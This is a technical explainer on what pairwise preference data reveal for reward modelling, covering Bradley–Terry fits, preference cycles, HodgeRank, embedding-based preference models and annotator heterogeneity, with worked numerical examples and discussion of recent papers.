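Most analyses assume a Bradley–Terry model and ask how well one can estimate its scores. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the records instead. For a given prompt, let $n_{AB}$ be the share of records in which A is the chosen response and B the rejected one. The *conditional preference distribution* is the probability that A wins, given that a record compares A with B:

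$$\omega_{AB} = \frac{n_{AB}}{n_{AB} + n_{BA}}$$

Unlimited records determine this probability for every pair that appears in them, whether the labels came from people, a language model or a rule. A Bradley–Terry score reproduces the probabilities exactly if and only if each response has a positive number $h$ such that, for every compared pair,

$$\frac{n_{AB}}{n_{BA}} = \frac{h_A}{h_B}$$

The score of A is then $\log h_A$, and odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If A beats B with odds of 3 to 1 and B beats C with odds of 5 to 1, A must beat C with odds of 15 to 1. Equivalently, the log-odds must sum to zero around any loop of comparisons, such as A to B to C and back to A.

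This rule lets a score predict pairs that nobody compared, but *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) shows that when some choices are nearly certain, small changes in their probabilities can greatly change the predictions. Suppose B beats C in 98% of comparisons. If A also beats C 98% of the time, the model gives A a 50% chance of beating B. That chance rises to 67% if A beats C 99% of the time, and to 95% if A beats C 99.9% of the time.

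The condition can fail only where comparisons form a loop. Many public datasets have only one pair of responses per prompt, so they contain no loops. Some score then fits the choices on each prompt exactly, unless the choices are unanimous, which would require an infinite difference between the two responses' scores. A network can misfit the other choices only because it has to use the same weights for many prompts.

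A developer can also guarantee an exact score by drawing winners and losers independently. Suppose that, for each prompt, the winner comes from one distribution $p_+$ and the loser from another distribution $p_-$. The odds of A over B in the records are then $p_+(A)\,p_-(B)$ to $p_+(B)\,p_-(A)$. Pukdee and colleagues use this to prove that a Bradley–Terry model holds with the score

$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_-(y \mid x)}$$

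For example, a developer might always label a strong model's answer as chosen and a weak model's answer as rejected. If the strong model writes A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the weak model writes them with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the scores are 1.10, 0 and −1.61. These scores fit the data perfectly, although nobody compared the answers. The score measures how much more often the strong model writes an answer than the weak one does. If the strong model happens to use more bullet points, bullet points will raise the score.

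A perfect fit shows only that some independent pair of distributions would give the same choice probabilities, not that the actual winners and losers were independent. Pukdee and colleagues warn that the Bradley–Terry model may be wrong when the winner is an edited version of the loser, because the two responses then depend strongly on each other.

### The closest score depends on the pairs

When no exact score exists, the usual training loss finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the data in *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. For a pair whose first response wins with probability $p$ and for which the model predicts $q$, the divergence is

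$$D(p \,\|\, q) = p \log \frac{p}{q} + (1-p) \log \frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

It is zero if the prediction is right and positive otherwise, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Pukdee and colleagues prove that

$$\text{loss}(r) = \text{constant} + \sum_{\text{pairs}} w \, D\big(\omega \,\|\, \sigma(r - r')\big)$$

where $w$ is the share of records that compare the pair, and $r$ and $r'$ are the scores of its two responses. The constant is the loss of a perfect predictor, so the sum is the cost of relying on the fitted score.

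They checked this result with simulated choices among 16 items. One set followed a Bradley–Terry model. For the other, they altered the probabilities so that no score fitted exactly but the closest score stayed the same. With about 131,000 records, small networks came close to that score in both cases. Their predicted choice probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points in the first case and 6.6 in the second.

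A cycle is the clearest case of failure. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in two thirds of comparisons, and annotators compare the three pairs equally often. Every response wins half its comparisons overall, so the best fit gives all three the same score and predicts 0.5 for every pair. The cost per comparison is

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\log\tfrac{2/3}{1/2} + \tfrac{1}{3}\log\tfrac{1/3}{1/2} \approx 0.057 \text{ nats}$$

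Someone who knew about the cycle could predict 67% of the choices, but the score predicts only 50%. Annotators with no preference would produce the same three equal scores.

Now suppose 80% of the records compare A with B, and 10% compare each of the other pairs. The best scores become 0.28 for A, 0 for C and −0.28 for B. These scores correctly rank A above B but give the wrong usual winner for both other pairs. The average excess loss nevertheless falls to 0.024 nats, because the model fits the most common pair well. Collecting mostly B–C pairs would put B first, and collecting mostly C–A pairs would put C first, even if nobody's preferences changed. A test set with the same mix of pairs wouldn't expose the problem.

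A single score can also misrank responses when the preferences contain no cycle. Let B be a poem with a typo, A the same poem with the typo corrected, and C a different poem. Annotators choose A over B 95% of the time because the typo is the only difference. They choose A over C 55% of the time and B over C 52% of the time, because their taste in poems matters more to them than a typo. If each pair is sampled equally often, the best fit predicts 80% for A over B, 70% for A over C and 37% for B over C. The fit ranks B below C, even though annotators slightly prefer B, because B loses so heavily to A.

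This follows from a result that *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) credits to Siththaranjan and colleagues. At the best fit, each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. If annotators compare all pairs equally often, the score therefore ranks responses by their average win rate, which voting theorists call the Borda count. In the example, C wins 46.5% of its comparisons and B wins 28.5%.

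Xiao and colleagues propose collecting several labels for each pair and training only on the majority's choice. The score then ranks responses by how many others they beat, which puts A, B and C in the order that majorities prefer. But a 52% majority counts as much as a 95% one. When majorities agree with a single ranking, as they do here, the labels also never contradict one another, so the scores have no finite best values unless the developer adds a penalty.

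Even if an exact score exists, the choice of pairs affects how well finite data can identify it. Pukdee and colleagues say a dataset has low *connectivity* when two candidate scores can nearly agree on the collected pairs but differ on the responses of interest. They trained linear scores on fixed activations from a Llama model, using 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets, and tested them on UltraFeedback, a general instruction-following dataset. Two safety-focused datasets had low connectivity to this test and gave accuracies of 74.0% and 74.8%. SHP had the highest connectivity and reached 78.4%. UltraFeedback's own training pairs gave the highest accuracy, 82.2%, with lower connectivity than SHP but larger score differences. Four datasets are too few to separate the effects of connectivity and score differences from the advantage of training on data like the test.

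### Degrees of transitivity

The poems have a clear majority order, but they violate strong stochastic transitivity, which here requires A to beat C at least 95% of the time, the larger of the other two rates. There are two weaker forms. Suppose A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, a study of how nematode worms choose between odours, sets out their usual definitions:

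- *Weak stochastic transitivity* requires A to beat C at least half the time.
- Moderate stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least as often as the smaller of the other two rates.

| A over B | B over C | A over C | Strictest condition met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 67% | 33% | None: the majority preferences form a cycle |
| 95% | 52% | 51% | Weak |
| 95% | 52% | 55% | Moderate |
| 60% | 60% | 90% | Strong, but no exact Bradley–Terry score |
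| 60% | 60% | 69% | Exact Bradley–Terry score |

Only a violation of the weak form is a cycle. A violation of the strong form often means that some pairs, such as two versions of one poem, are easier to compare than others.

A looser requirement is that the response most people prefer in each pair gets the higher score. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that such a score exists exactly when the majority preferences contain no cycle. The formula linking score differences to probabilities does not matter here, so the poems and the fourth row of the table both have such a score.

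The strong form still has a practical advantage, because it lets one comparison inform many others. It implies that if A ranks above B, A does at least as well as B against every other response. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) notes that if only the weak or moderate form is assumed, no method can guarantee accurate estimates of all the choice probabilities, even as the numbers of items and comparisons grow.

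### Cycles in groups and in individuals

A group can produce a cycle even when each member has a consistent ranking. Suppose a third of annotators rank the responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. The first and third groups prefer A to B, the first and second prefer B to C, and the second and third prefer C to A. Each preference has a two-thirds majority, and together they form the cycle above. Voting theorists call this the Condorcet paradox.

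Two thirds is also the limit for a symmetrical cycle of this kind. According to *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, any mixture of consistent rankings satisfies

$$P(A \text{ over } B) + P(B \text{ over } C) - P(A \text{ over } C) \le 1$$

The two-thirds cycle gives exactly 1. A cycle with three-quarters majorities would give 1.25, so no mixture of consistent rankings could produce it. A weaker cycle could come from individuals who have cyclic preferences or from individuals who have consistent rankings but disagree with each other. Whether the groups can be identified from the records is a separate question.

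A single person's preferences can form a cycle if the person switches between criteria. For example, someone might pick the gamble with the larger prize unless the chances of winning differ by at least ten percentage points, and then pick the one with the better chance. This person prefers a 30% chance of $5 to a 35% chance of $4.50, and a 35% chance of $4.50 to a 40% chance of $4, but prefers a 40% chance of $4 to a 30% chance of $5. An annotator who picks the shorter answer unless the longer one is noticeably more accurate could form a cycle in the same way.

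The psychologist Amos Tversky tested for such cycles with specially constructed gambles and reported in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) that some people violated transitivity consistently and predictably. *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order* (Birnbaum and Gutierrez, 2007) explains that the finding remained disputed because the statistical analysis did not allow each participant to have a different true order of preference. *Risky decision making* raises a similar objection to later evidence, which a mixture of transitive preferences with some mistakes added could also have produced. *Transitivity of preferences* reconsidered Tversky's data and those of more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and found no unambiguous evidence that any individual was intransitive. Its argument relies on the same fact as the example of the three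 groups, that choice rates can violate weak stochastic transitivity even if the preference behind every choice is transitive.

By contrast, Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, found cycles in people's preferences. They designed sets of lotteries based on a known paradox, in which each lottery will probably pay more than the next, and the last will probably pay more than the first. For example, suppose three lotteries each pay one of three amounts with equal probability. The first pays 2, 4 or 9, the second pays 1, 6 or 8, and the third pays 3, 5 or 7. The first pays more than the second with probability 5/9, the second pays more than the third with the same probability, and so does the third compared with the first. For some sets of lotteries, cycles were the most common pattern of preference, even after Butler and Pogrebna considered whether random but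 transitive choice could explain the results. The 2025 review *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* nevertheless describes violations of transitivity as relatively scarce. The evidence suggests that carefully designed options can produce cycles in an individual's preferences, but that cycles are not typical of everyday choices.

These experiments used gambles rather than chatbot answers, and any cycles in people's preferences between chatbot answers wouldn't show up in most preference data because of its format. A single pair per prompt can't form a cycle, and pairs taken from one person's ranking, as in InstructGPT, are always consistent with each other. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) looked for intransitive triples in two current preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2, but Llama 3 models made the choices, so its counts describe those models and not human annotators.

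Even three separately labelled pairs give little evidence of whether majority preferences form a cycle. If a different random member of the three groups labels each pair, the labels form a cycle with probability $(2/3)^3 + (1/3)^3 = 1/3$, compared with 1/4 for coin flips. So this population, whose majority preferences do form a cycle, still produces labels consistent with a ranking two-thirds of the time. Xiao and colleagues prove that if each pair has exactly one label and the labels agree with a ranking, the fitted score recovers that ranking. They offer this as a reason why RLHF works well in practice. But the recovered ranking depends on who labelled each pair, and a different draw of annotators could have produced another.

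Curation may also remove cycles. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a pipeline that corrects or gives less weight to labels that form cycles contradicting a trusted reward model. This can remove real disagreement as well as mistakes, so a low rate of cycles in the finished data would not show that the annotators' preferences were transitive.

### Measuring what a score leaves out

*Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) introduced a method, usually called HodgeRank, that can measure how much of the data a score fails to capture. It gives each compared pair a number, such as the log-odds that the first item beats the second. It then uses least squares to find the scores whose differences best match those numbers, giving more weight to pairs with more comparisons.

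The differences between the fitted scores form the *gradient* part of the data, and the rest is the *cyclic* part. The two parts are orthogonal, so their squared sizes add up to the squared size of the original data. In the two-thirds cycle, each pair has log-odds of 0.69, the gradient part is zero and all of the data is cyclic. Jiang and colleagues call the size of the cyclic part a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking, since a smaller cyclic part means the scores can be trusted more.

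The cyclic part consists of inconsistencies within triangles and inconsistencies around longer loops whose triangles are all consistent. Inconsistencies within triangles often affect only items of similar rank. For instance, diners' combined preferences might form one cycle among three fast foods and another among three delicacies, even though nearly all diners prefer any delicacy to any fast food. A score would then reliably rank the delicacies above the fast foods, but its order within each group would be unreliable.

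The cyclic part can be large even when the majority preferences contain no cycle. For the poems, the log-odds are 2.94 for A over B, 0.08 for B over C and −0.20 for C over A, which sum to 2.82. HodgeRank assigns a third of this sum, 0.94, to each pair as the cyclic part. The cyclic part makes up 30% of the total squared size of the log-odds, although majorities prefer A to B, B to C and A to C. It measures any failure of the log-odds to sum to zero around a loop, including failures caused by unequal difficulty. Like the Bradley–Terry fit, HodgeRank ranks C above B here.

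The method needs repeated comparisons of the same pairs, because the log-odds are infinite when all the choices agree. It also needs comparisons that form loops, such as A with B, B with C, and C with A. If each prompt has only one pair, the cyclic part is always zero, even when the annotators' preferences are cyclic.

### Replacing the score with a vector

Other models represent cycles directly. The *general preference model* of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, gives each response a vector, or *embedding*, instead of a score. In two dimensions, if A has the vector $(a_1, a_2)$ and B has $(b_1, b_2)$, the log-odds of A over B are

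$$s(A,B) = a_1 b_2 - a_2 b_1$$

This product is *skew-symmetric*, which means that swapping A and B reverses its sign, as log-odds require. If every second coordinate is 1, the formula reduces to $a_1 - b_1$, which is the Bradley–Terry model. Three vectors of length 0.89 that point 120 degrees apart reproduce the two-thirds cycle. With enough additional pairs of coordinates, whose products are summed, the model can represent any choice probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 among a finite set of responses.

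A language model computes the embedding from the text of the prompt and response, so it needs to process each response only once. Some earlier models can also represent cycles, but they process both responses together, so they need a separate calculation for every pair, and their output can depend on which response comes first.

Zhang and colleagues built artificial cycles from UltraFeedback, which rates responses on several qualities. In one, they picked the preferred response by its honesty rating in some comparisons, its truthfulness rating in others and its helpfulness rating in the rest. On four such datasets, their model predicted every held-out comparison correctly, while Bradley–Terry models scored between 50% and 63%. This shows that the model can learn cycles, but not that annotators produce them.

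The two-dimensional version has a limitation of its own. When all vectors have the same length, a response beats only those whose vectors lie within the half-turn to one side of its own. Three responses in a cycle surround the origin and never all fit in one half-turn, so no fourth response can beat all of them. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that more dimensions make this possible for some cycles, but that for any fixed number of dimensions there are cycles for which it remains impossible. Their *hybrid reward-cyclic model* therefore adds an ordinary score to the skew-symmetric product:

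$$s(A,B) = r_A - r_B + v_A^\top W v_B$$

Here $v_A$ and $v_B$ are the embeddings and $W$ is a fixed matrix that makes the product skew-symmetric. A response with a high enough score $r$ beats all the others, however complicated the cycle among them.

### What remains unidentified in the embeddings

Unlimited comparisons identify the log-odds for each compared pair, but not the vectors that produce them. Rotating every two-dimensional vector by the same angle leaves $a_1 b_2 - a_2 b_1$ unchanged. Doubling all the first coordinates and halving all the second ones also leaves it unchanged, though Zhang and colleagues rule this out in practice by giving every vector length 1. When several pairs of coordinates carry equal weight, some rotations mix the pairs without changing any prediction. Zhang and colleagues suggest that different pairs of coordinates may capture qualities such as helpfulness,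 correctness and style. Good predictions don't confirm this, because a mixed version of the embedding would predict equally well.

The hybrid model's two parts can also trade places. Add the same vector $u$ to every embedding and the product becomes

$$(v_A + u)^\top W (v_B + u) = v_A^\top W v_B + v_A^\top W u - v_B^\top W u$$

The last two terms are a difference between a number for A and a number for B, like a difference in scores. Subtracting $v^\top W u$ from each response's score $r$ therefore cancels the change. Huang and colleagues separate the score from the cycle using a theorem that gives a unique split if the embeddings average to zero. They found that the embeddings in a trained model averaged about (0.13, −0.51) instead, and they acknowledge that the part meant for cycles may contain some of the ranking. Fixing the length of the vectors generally prevents an exact trade between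 the two parts, but it doesn't make the vectors average to zero.

The average also depends on which responses it includes. If the embeddings do average to zero, a response's score is, up to a constant, its average log-odds against the others in the group. In the two-thirds cycle, A scores well in a group that is mostly B and badly in one that is mostly C. Selecting different responses can therefore change the hybrid model's score, much as selecting different pairs can change the Bradley–Terry score.

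*Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (Lee and Chen, 2025) avoids the problem by estimating the table of log-odds directly. Lee and Chen assume that a few strong patterns, plus weaker ones, explain most of the table, and prove that the estimates converge at the best possible rate. For professional matches of the strategy game StarCraft II, their best model implies that more than 70% of triples of players violate stochastic transitivity. Their definition is close to the strong form, so these violations need not be cycles. The method estimates results among a fixed set of players, whereas a reward model must also evaluate new responses.

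### Do the more flexible models predict better?

Zhang and colleagues trained both kinds of model on about 80,000 preference pairs and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of chosen and rejected responses. With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, accuracy was 74.9% for Bradley–Terry and 82.3% for the best embedding size. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it was 90.6% and 91.9%.

The advantage mostly disappeared when Huang and colleagues used RewardBench 2, which asks a model to pick the best of four responses in most of its tests:

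| Model | Gemma, 2 billion parameters | Llama, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| General preference model, 2 dimensions | 55.3% | 70.1% |
| General preference model, 4 dimensions | 56.4% | 69.7% |
| Hybrid, 2 dimensions plus a score | 57.6% | 71.0% |
| Hybrid, 4 dimensions plus a score | 57.1% | 70.7% |

The best hybrid beats the best alternative by 1.2 points with Gemma and 0.9 with Llama. Small design changes have effects of a similar size. Removing the rule that embeddings have length 1 raised the larger Llama hybrid from 70.7% to 71.3%, above every model in the table, but lowered the smaller one by one point.

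A better result on these benchmarks also isn't evidence of cycles. If one response is correct and the others are wrong, a single score can rank the correct one first. The embeddings may instead help by making training easier or giving the network more flexibility.

The models differ more in what they imply for training a language model. If preferences among three responses form a cycle, no response is best, and a Bradley–Terry reward that scores them equally leaves the reference model's probabilities for them unchanged. Zhang and colleagues instead treat training as a game between two models, each trained to write responses that beat the other's. Without a penalty for leaving the reference model, the solution for the symmetrical two-thirds cycle gives A, B and C a probability of one third each, because any other mixture loses on average to one of the three.

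They tested this approach by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for three rounds and comparing its answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, which also acted as judge. After the third round, the general preference model gave a higher win rate than Bradley–Terry in all four settings where the two could be compared, by 0.7 to 4.1 percentage points. It also led to longer answers, and after a correction for length its win rate was 1.4 to 4.5 points lower than Bradley–Terry's in all four. Huang and colleagues report a length-corrected win rate of 52.2% for their hybrid, against 48.8% for Bradley–Terry, when training a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. But they used a different training procedure with the hybrid, which emphasizes the score early on and brings in the cyclic part gradually, so this comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of representing cycles.

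## Can the data reveal that annotators want different things?

Anonymous choices between two responses usually can't reveal whether annotators want different things, because indecision and differences in preference can produce the same votes. Records that link several choices to the same person contain more information, as do choices among three or more responses. Without either kind of data, a developer has to assume something about the population, such as that it consists of exactly two groups.

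### A majority for A and an average for B

Suppose 70% of annotators prefer response A by 1 logit (a unit of log-odds) and the other 30% prefer B by 3. Members of the first group choose A 73.1% of the time, and members of the second choose it 4.7% of the time. If a random annotator judges each comparison, A's win rate is

$$0.7 \times 0.731 + 0.3 \times 0.047 = 0.526$$

A Bradley–Terry model fitted to this pair therefore puts A ahead by $\log(0.526/0.474) = 0.10$. But the mean difference in utility is $0.7 \times 1 - 0.3 \times 3 = -0.2$, so B is better on average. A population in which everyone prefers A by 0.10 would produce the same data, so collecting more anonymous votes on this pair could not distinguish the two populations.

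Strong preferences lose influence because the logistic curve flattens. Tripling a preference from 1 logit to 3 raises the chance that an annotator acts on it only from 73% to 95%. *The Sign Estimator* similarly describes the standard method as giving weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

Using the mean as the target needs justification. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) defends it on the grounds that comparisons determine each person's utilities only up to an added constant. A rule for combining people's utilities should therefore rank responses the same way whatever those constants are. The paper proves that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums do so. Maximizing the utility of the worst-off group fails this requirement because the constants determine which group counts as worst off.

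Taking the mean still assumes that everyone's utilities have the same unit. We can infer utilities from choices only relative to the noise in those choices, and the 30% might read more carefully and have a third of the noise. Their 3 logits would then represent the same strength of preference as the others' 1 logit, and the mean would favour A by 0.4.

### One comparison per person

Collecting votes on more responses doesn't solve the problem in general. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study people whose utilities lie between 0 and 1. Each person follows their own Bradley–Terry model, so their log-odds of choosing A over B are $k(u_A - u_B)$, where $k$ is the inverse of the noise scale and is the same for everyone. They prove that if each person makes only one comparison, no method can reliably find the response with the highest mean utility, even with unlimited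 people.

The proof constructs a population in which each response in a pair is chosen half the time. Let $k$ be 5. About 20% of people have utility 1 for one response, S, and 0 for all the others. The remaining 80% have utility 0 for S and 0.1 for each of the others. The minority almost always choose S and the majority choose it 38% of the time, so S wins half its comparisons. Any two of the other responses also split evenly, because everyone is indifferent between them. The data therefore look the same whichever response is S, and a method can identify S only by guessing. But the mean utility of S is 0.20, about 2.5 times that of any other response, which is 0.08.

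Gölz and colleagues call the worst-case ratio between the best achievable mean utility and the mean utility that a method achieves its *distortion*. With one comparison per person and many responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{k}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}}$$

This is 2.53 when $k$ is 5 and close to $k/2$ when $k$ is large. The loss is greatest when people choose consistently, because the logistic curve then compresses strong preferences the most.

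If each person makes two or more comparisons, the data can show signs that annotators want different things, because people who choose S over one response will also tend to choose it over the next. However, the same limit applies to any method that rarely selects a response if a majority prefers every alternative to it. The proof changes the population slightly so that S narrowly loses every comparison. The limit applies to both RLHF and training by a game between two models, so extra comparisons per person don't help if the method ignores who made them.

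The game-based approach achieves the best possible distortion, while RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with $k$ when RLHF has to stay close to a reference model. Shirali and colleagues show that DPO's implied scores also depend on which alternatives the developer sampled. They derive an approximate correction for DPO that needs only pairs of records labelled by the same person.

### Asking the same person again

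In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) work out what different kinds of records reveal about a single pair. An even split could come from people who all choose at random, from two equal groups with fixed and opposite preferences, or from people who have no preference and pick a side only because they have to. Anonymous forced choices can't distinguish these three cases. An option to abstain reveals how many people have no preference, and asking the same annotators twice reveals how much they differ from one another.

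To see why, let $p$ be an annotator's probability of choosing A. Two annotators disagree with probability $2\,\bar p\,(1-\bar p)$, where $\bar p$ is the average of $p$ over the population. Two answers from the same annotator disagree with average probability $2\,\overline{p(1-p)}$. The second rate is lower by $2\,\mathrm{Var}(p)$. In the 70/30 population, different annotators disagree 49.9% of the time, but two answers from the same annotator disagree only 30.2% of the time. If everyone preferred A by 0.10, both rates would be 49.9%.

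Two answers per person still don't determine which response has the higher mean utility. Suppose half the annotators prefer A by 1.65 logits and half prefer B by 1.31. As in the 70/30 population, A wins 52.6% of comparisons and an annotator's two answers disagree 30.2% of the time, but the mean now favours A by 0.17 logits. A third answer from each annotator would distinguish the two populations, because A wins all three comparisons with 30.0% of annotators in this population and 27.4% in the 70/30 one.

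Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, generalize this. They sample a user and a task, and ask for $d$ comparisons of the same two models in that one context. The chance of any particular sequence with $w$ wins for A is $p^w(1-p)^{d-w}$, a polynomial in $p$ of degree $d$. Unlimited contexts therefore reveal the averages of $p, p^2, \ldots, p^d$ and nothing else. The preference in logits, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, isn't a polynomial, but it equals an infinite series of them:

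$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \sum_{j=1}^{\infty} \frac{p^j - (1-p)^j}{j}$$

Since $p^j$ is the chance that A wins $j$ comparisons in a row, $d$ comparisons per annotator are enough to estimate the first $d$ terms. For the 70/30 population, the sum is 0.05 after one term and 0.08 after three. It first turns negative at the eighth term and eventually reaches −0.2, so eight comparisons per annotator give the right winner.

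Because the error from stopping at $d$ terms shrinks exponentially with $d$, the number of repeats needs to grow only as the logarithm of one over the gap in mean utility. If nobody's preference exceeds 3 logits, Aiyer and Shao's bound guarantees the right winner after 36 repeats for a mean gap of 0.2 logits, 45 for 0.1, and 55 for 0.05. The number of contexts required grows much faster, roughly as one over the gap squared.

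No method can improve on the logarithm. For any $d$, Aiyer and Shao construct two populations that agree on the first $d$ averages but have opposite mean preferences, like the 70/30 and 50/50 populations above. The largest gap that can go undetected this way shrinks no faster than exponentially with $d$.

The obvious method estimates each context's utility difference by maximum likelihood within the allowed range, then averages the estimates. It does much worse because cutting off estimates at the edge of the range biases them by about $1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of repeats per context, so $d$ has to grow as one over the gap squared. A randomized version of the series method needs few repeats in most contexts. In simulations with utilities between 0 and 1 and gaps from 0.06 down to 0.002, it averaged between 1 and 2.24 comparisons per context, though a few contexts needed many more.

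These results depend on three assumptions:

- The noise scale is known and the same for everyone. If it were wrong by a common factor, the ranking would stay the same, but differences in noise between people can reverse it.
- Utilities are bounded. Otherwise, a few people with extremely strong preferences could determine the mean, and no fixed number of repeats would measure how strong those preferences are.
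- A person's repeated answers are independent, given that person's utilities. If annotators remember and repeat their first answers, a population that prefers A by 0.10 will look like one in which 53% always want A and 47% always want B.

The last assumption is hard to satisfy with written responses because they are easy to recognize. Repeats are also rare in existing data. Aiyer and Shao cite a set of 240,000 arena votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three per user, and votes by one user on different prompts don't count as repeats.

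An assumption about the population can replace repeats. If people's utility differences are spread symmetrically around the mean, the response that wins most comparisons has the higher mean utility. Aiyer and Shao note that *The Sign Estimator* relies on this symmetry to recover average utility. The 70/30 population isn't symmetric, because the minority's preference is further from the mean than the majority's.

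### One choice among three responses

Responses to different prompts can share features, such as length or accuracy, which let a model combine information across many pairs. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) assumes that a person's utility for a response is $w \cdot \psi(x,y)$, where $\psi$ is a known list of features and $w$ contains that person's weights. The question is whether the data determine $f$, the distribution of $w$ in the population.

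One binary comparison per person can't reveal that annotators want different things, even with unlimited people. If half the population has weights $w$ and the other half has $-w$, their choices cancel and every pair splits evenly, whatever $w$ is. The same cancellation partly hides an uneven disagreement. A population with 60% at $w$ and 40% at $-w$ produces the same choice rates as one with 20% at $w$ and 80% indifferent.

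The average weight is easier to recover than the distribution, because the logistic curve is almost straight near zero. Suppose 70% of people weight a single feature at 1 and 30% weight it at −3. If A leads B by 1 on this feature, A wins 52.6% of comparisons, as before. If A leads by only 0.1, A wins 49.5%, which correctly shows that the average weight is negative. Gölz and colleagues' impossibility result still holds because they allow any utilities, so preferences between similar responses needn't be informative about other pairs. Even with the linear assumption, distinguishing 49.5% from 50% takes about 40,000 comparisons.

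With three options, opposite weights no longer cancel. Suppose one response has the feature and two don't. Indifferent people choose the first response a third of the time. If half the population weights the feature at 1 and half at −1, the first response wins 37% of the time, and with weights of 3 and −3 it wins 47%. Chidambaram and colleagues restate a theorem that Jeremy Fox and colleagues proved in 2012, by which a single choice per person can determine the whole distribution $f$. It assumes that people choose each response with probability proportional to $e^{w \cdot \psi(x,y)}$, and it has four conditions:

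- The absolute moments of the weights, $m_l = \int \lVert w \rVert^l f(w)\,dw$, are finite for every $l \ge 1$ and satisfy $\sum_{l \ge 1} m_l^{-1/l} = \infty$. This is the Carleman condition, which ensures that the moments determine the distribution. Normal, uniform and exponential distributions satisfy it.
- The feature vectors of the responses take values throughout an open set that includes the point where all of them are zero.
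- People's weights are independent of the features of the responses they see.
- Each choice is among at least three responses.

The second condition rules out datasets in which, for example, accurate responses are always long. The third fails if people's preferences are correlated with the kinds of questions they ask, as they may be when real users supply the prompts.

Separate binary comparisons can also reveal a person's weights, but only if that person makes enough of them. The feature differences have to span every dimension of $\psi$, so each person has to compare more different pairs as the number of features grows.

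Chidambaram and colleagues tested the advantage of offering three options instead of two on simulated people with one of three personalities, two of which were exact opposites. Each person chose once among phrases such as "act wild and crazy". An algorithm then sorted people into types and trained a separate model for each type. When people chose among three phrases, the models predicted the preferences of both opposed types with 58.4% accuracy, compared with 51.5% and 55.0% when they chose between two. Accuracy for the third type fell slightly, from 65.1% to 63.4%. Models trained on the true types were 71% to 77% accurate, so a distribution that is identifiable in theory can still be hard to estimate.

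Some developers already collect suitable data and then discard part of it. InstructGPT's annotators ranked several responses at a time, but splitting a ranking into pairs removes the link between choices made by the same person unless developers record it.

### When pooled comparisons can separate two groups

*On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves a more encouraging result for anonymous pairs. Suppose the population has exactly two groups, each with its own Bradley–Terry scores for the same items. If there are at least five items, the choice rates determine both groups' scores and sizes for almost all such populations.

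Four items aren't enough because they give only 6 choice rates for 7 unknowns. In general, $n$ items give $n(n-1)/2$ rates, and the $2n-1$ unknowns are the $n-1$ score differences for each of the two groups and the first group's share. Five items give 10 rates for 9 unknowns. Having enough equations doesn't guarantee a single solution, so Zhang and colleagues use algebraic geometry to show that there is normally only one, apart from swapping the names of the groups.

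"Almost all" means that the exceptions form a set of measure zero, like a line on a page. They include two equal groups with exactly opposite scores and the population with the special response S. The negative results therefore don't conflict with this one. Chidambaram and colleagues ask whether every distribution of weights is identifiable, and one counterexample is enough to show that the answer is no. Gölz and colleagues ask for a worst-case guarantee, which the rare exceptions determine.

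Earlier positive results on mixtures mostly used richer data, such as full rankings or several comparisons known to come from the same user. The table compares the main cases.

| What each person supplies | Assumptions | What unlimited data determine |
|---|---|---|
| One choice between two | Any utilities from 0 to 1 | Not always the response with the highest mean utility |
| One choice between two | Linear utilities, known features | Not the distribution of weights |
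| One choice between two | Exactly two groups, at least five items | Both groups' scores and sizes, with rare exceptions |
| One choice among three | Linear utilities, known and varied features | The distribution of weights |
| Two choices on the same pair | Independent repeats | How much choice probabilities vary between people |
| About $\log(1/\text{gap})$ choices on the same pair | Independent repeats, bounded utilities, known common noise | The ranking by mean utility |

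The two-group result is of limited use for typical preference data. It requires accurate choice rates for all ten pairs of five items, while most records have one vote on one pair per prompt. Groups that are only close to an exception can also be impossible to separate with finite data. If the population has three groups, or a continuous range of preferences, the two fitted groups may not correspond to any actual people.

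Nor does the poor fit of a single Bradley–Terry score prove that annotators differ, since cyclic preferences within individuals could also cause it.

### Annotators' weights on learned features

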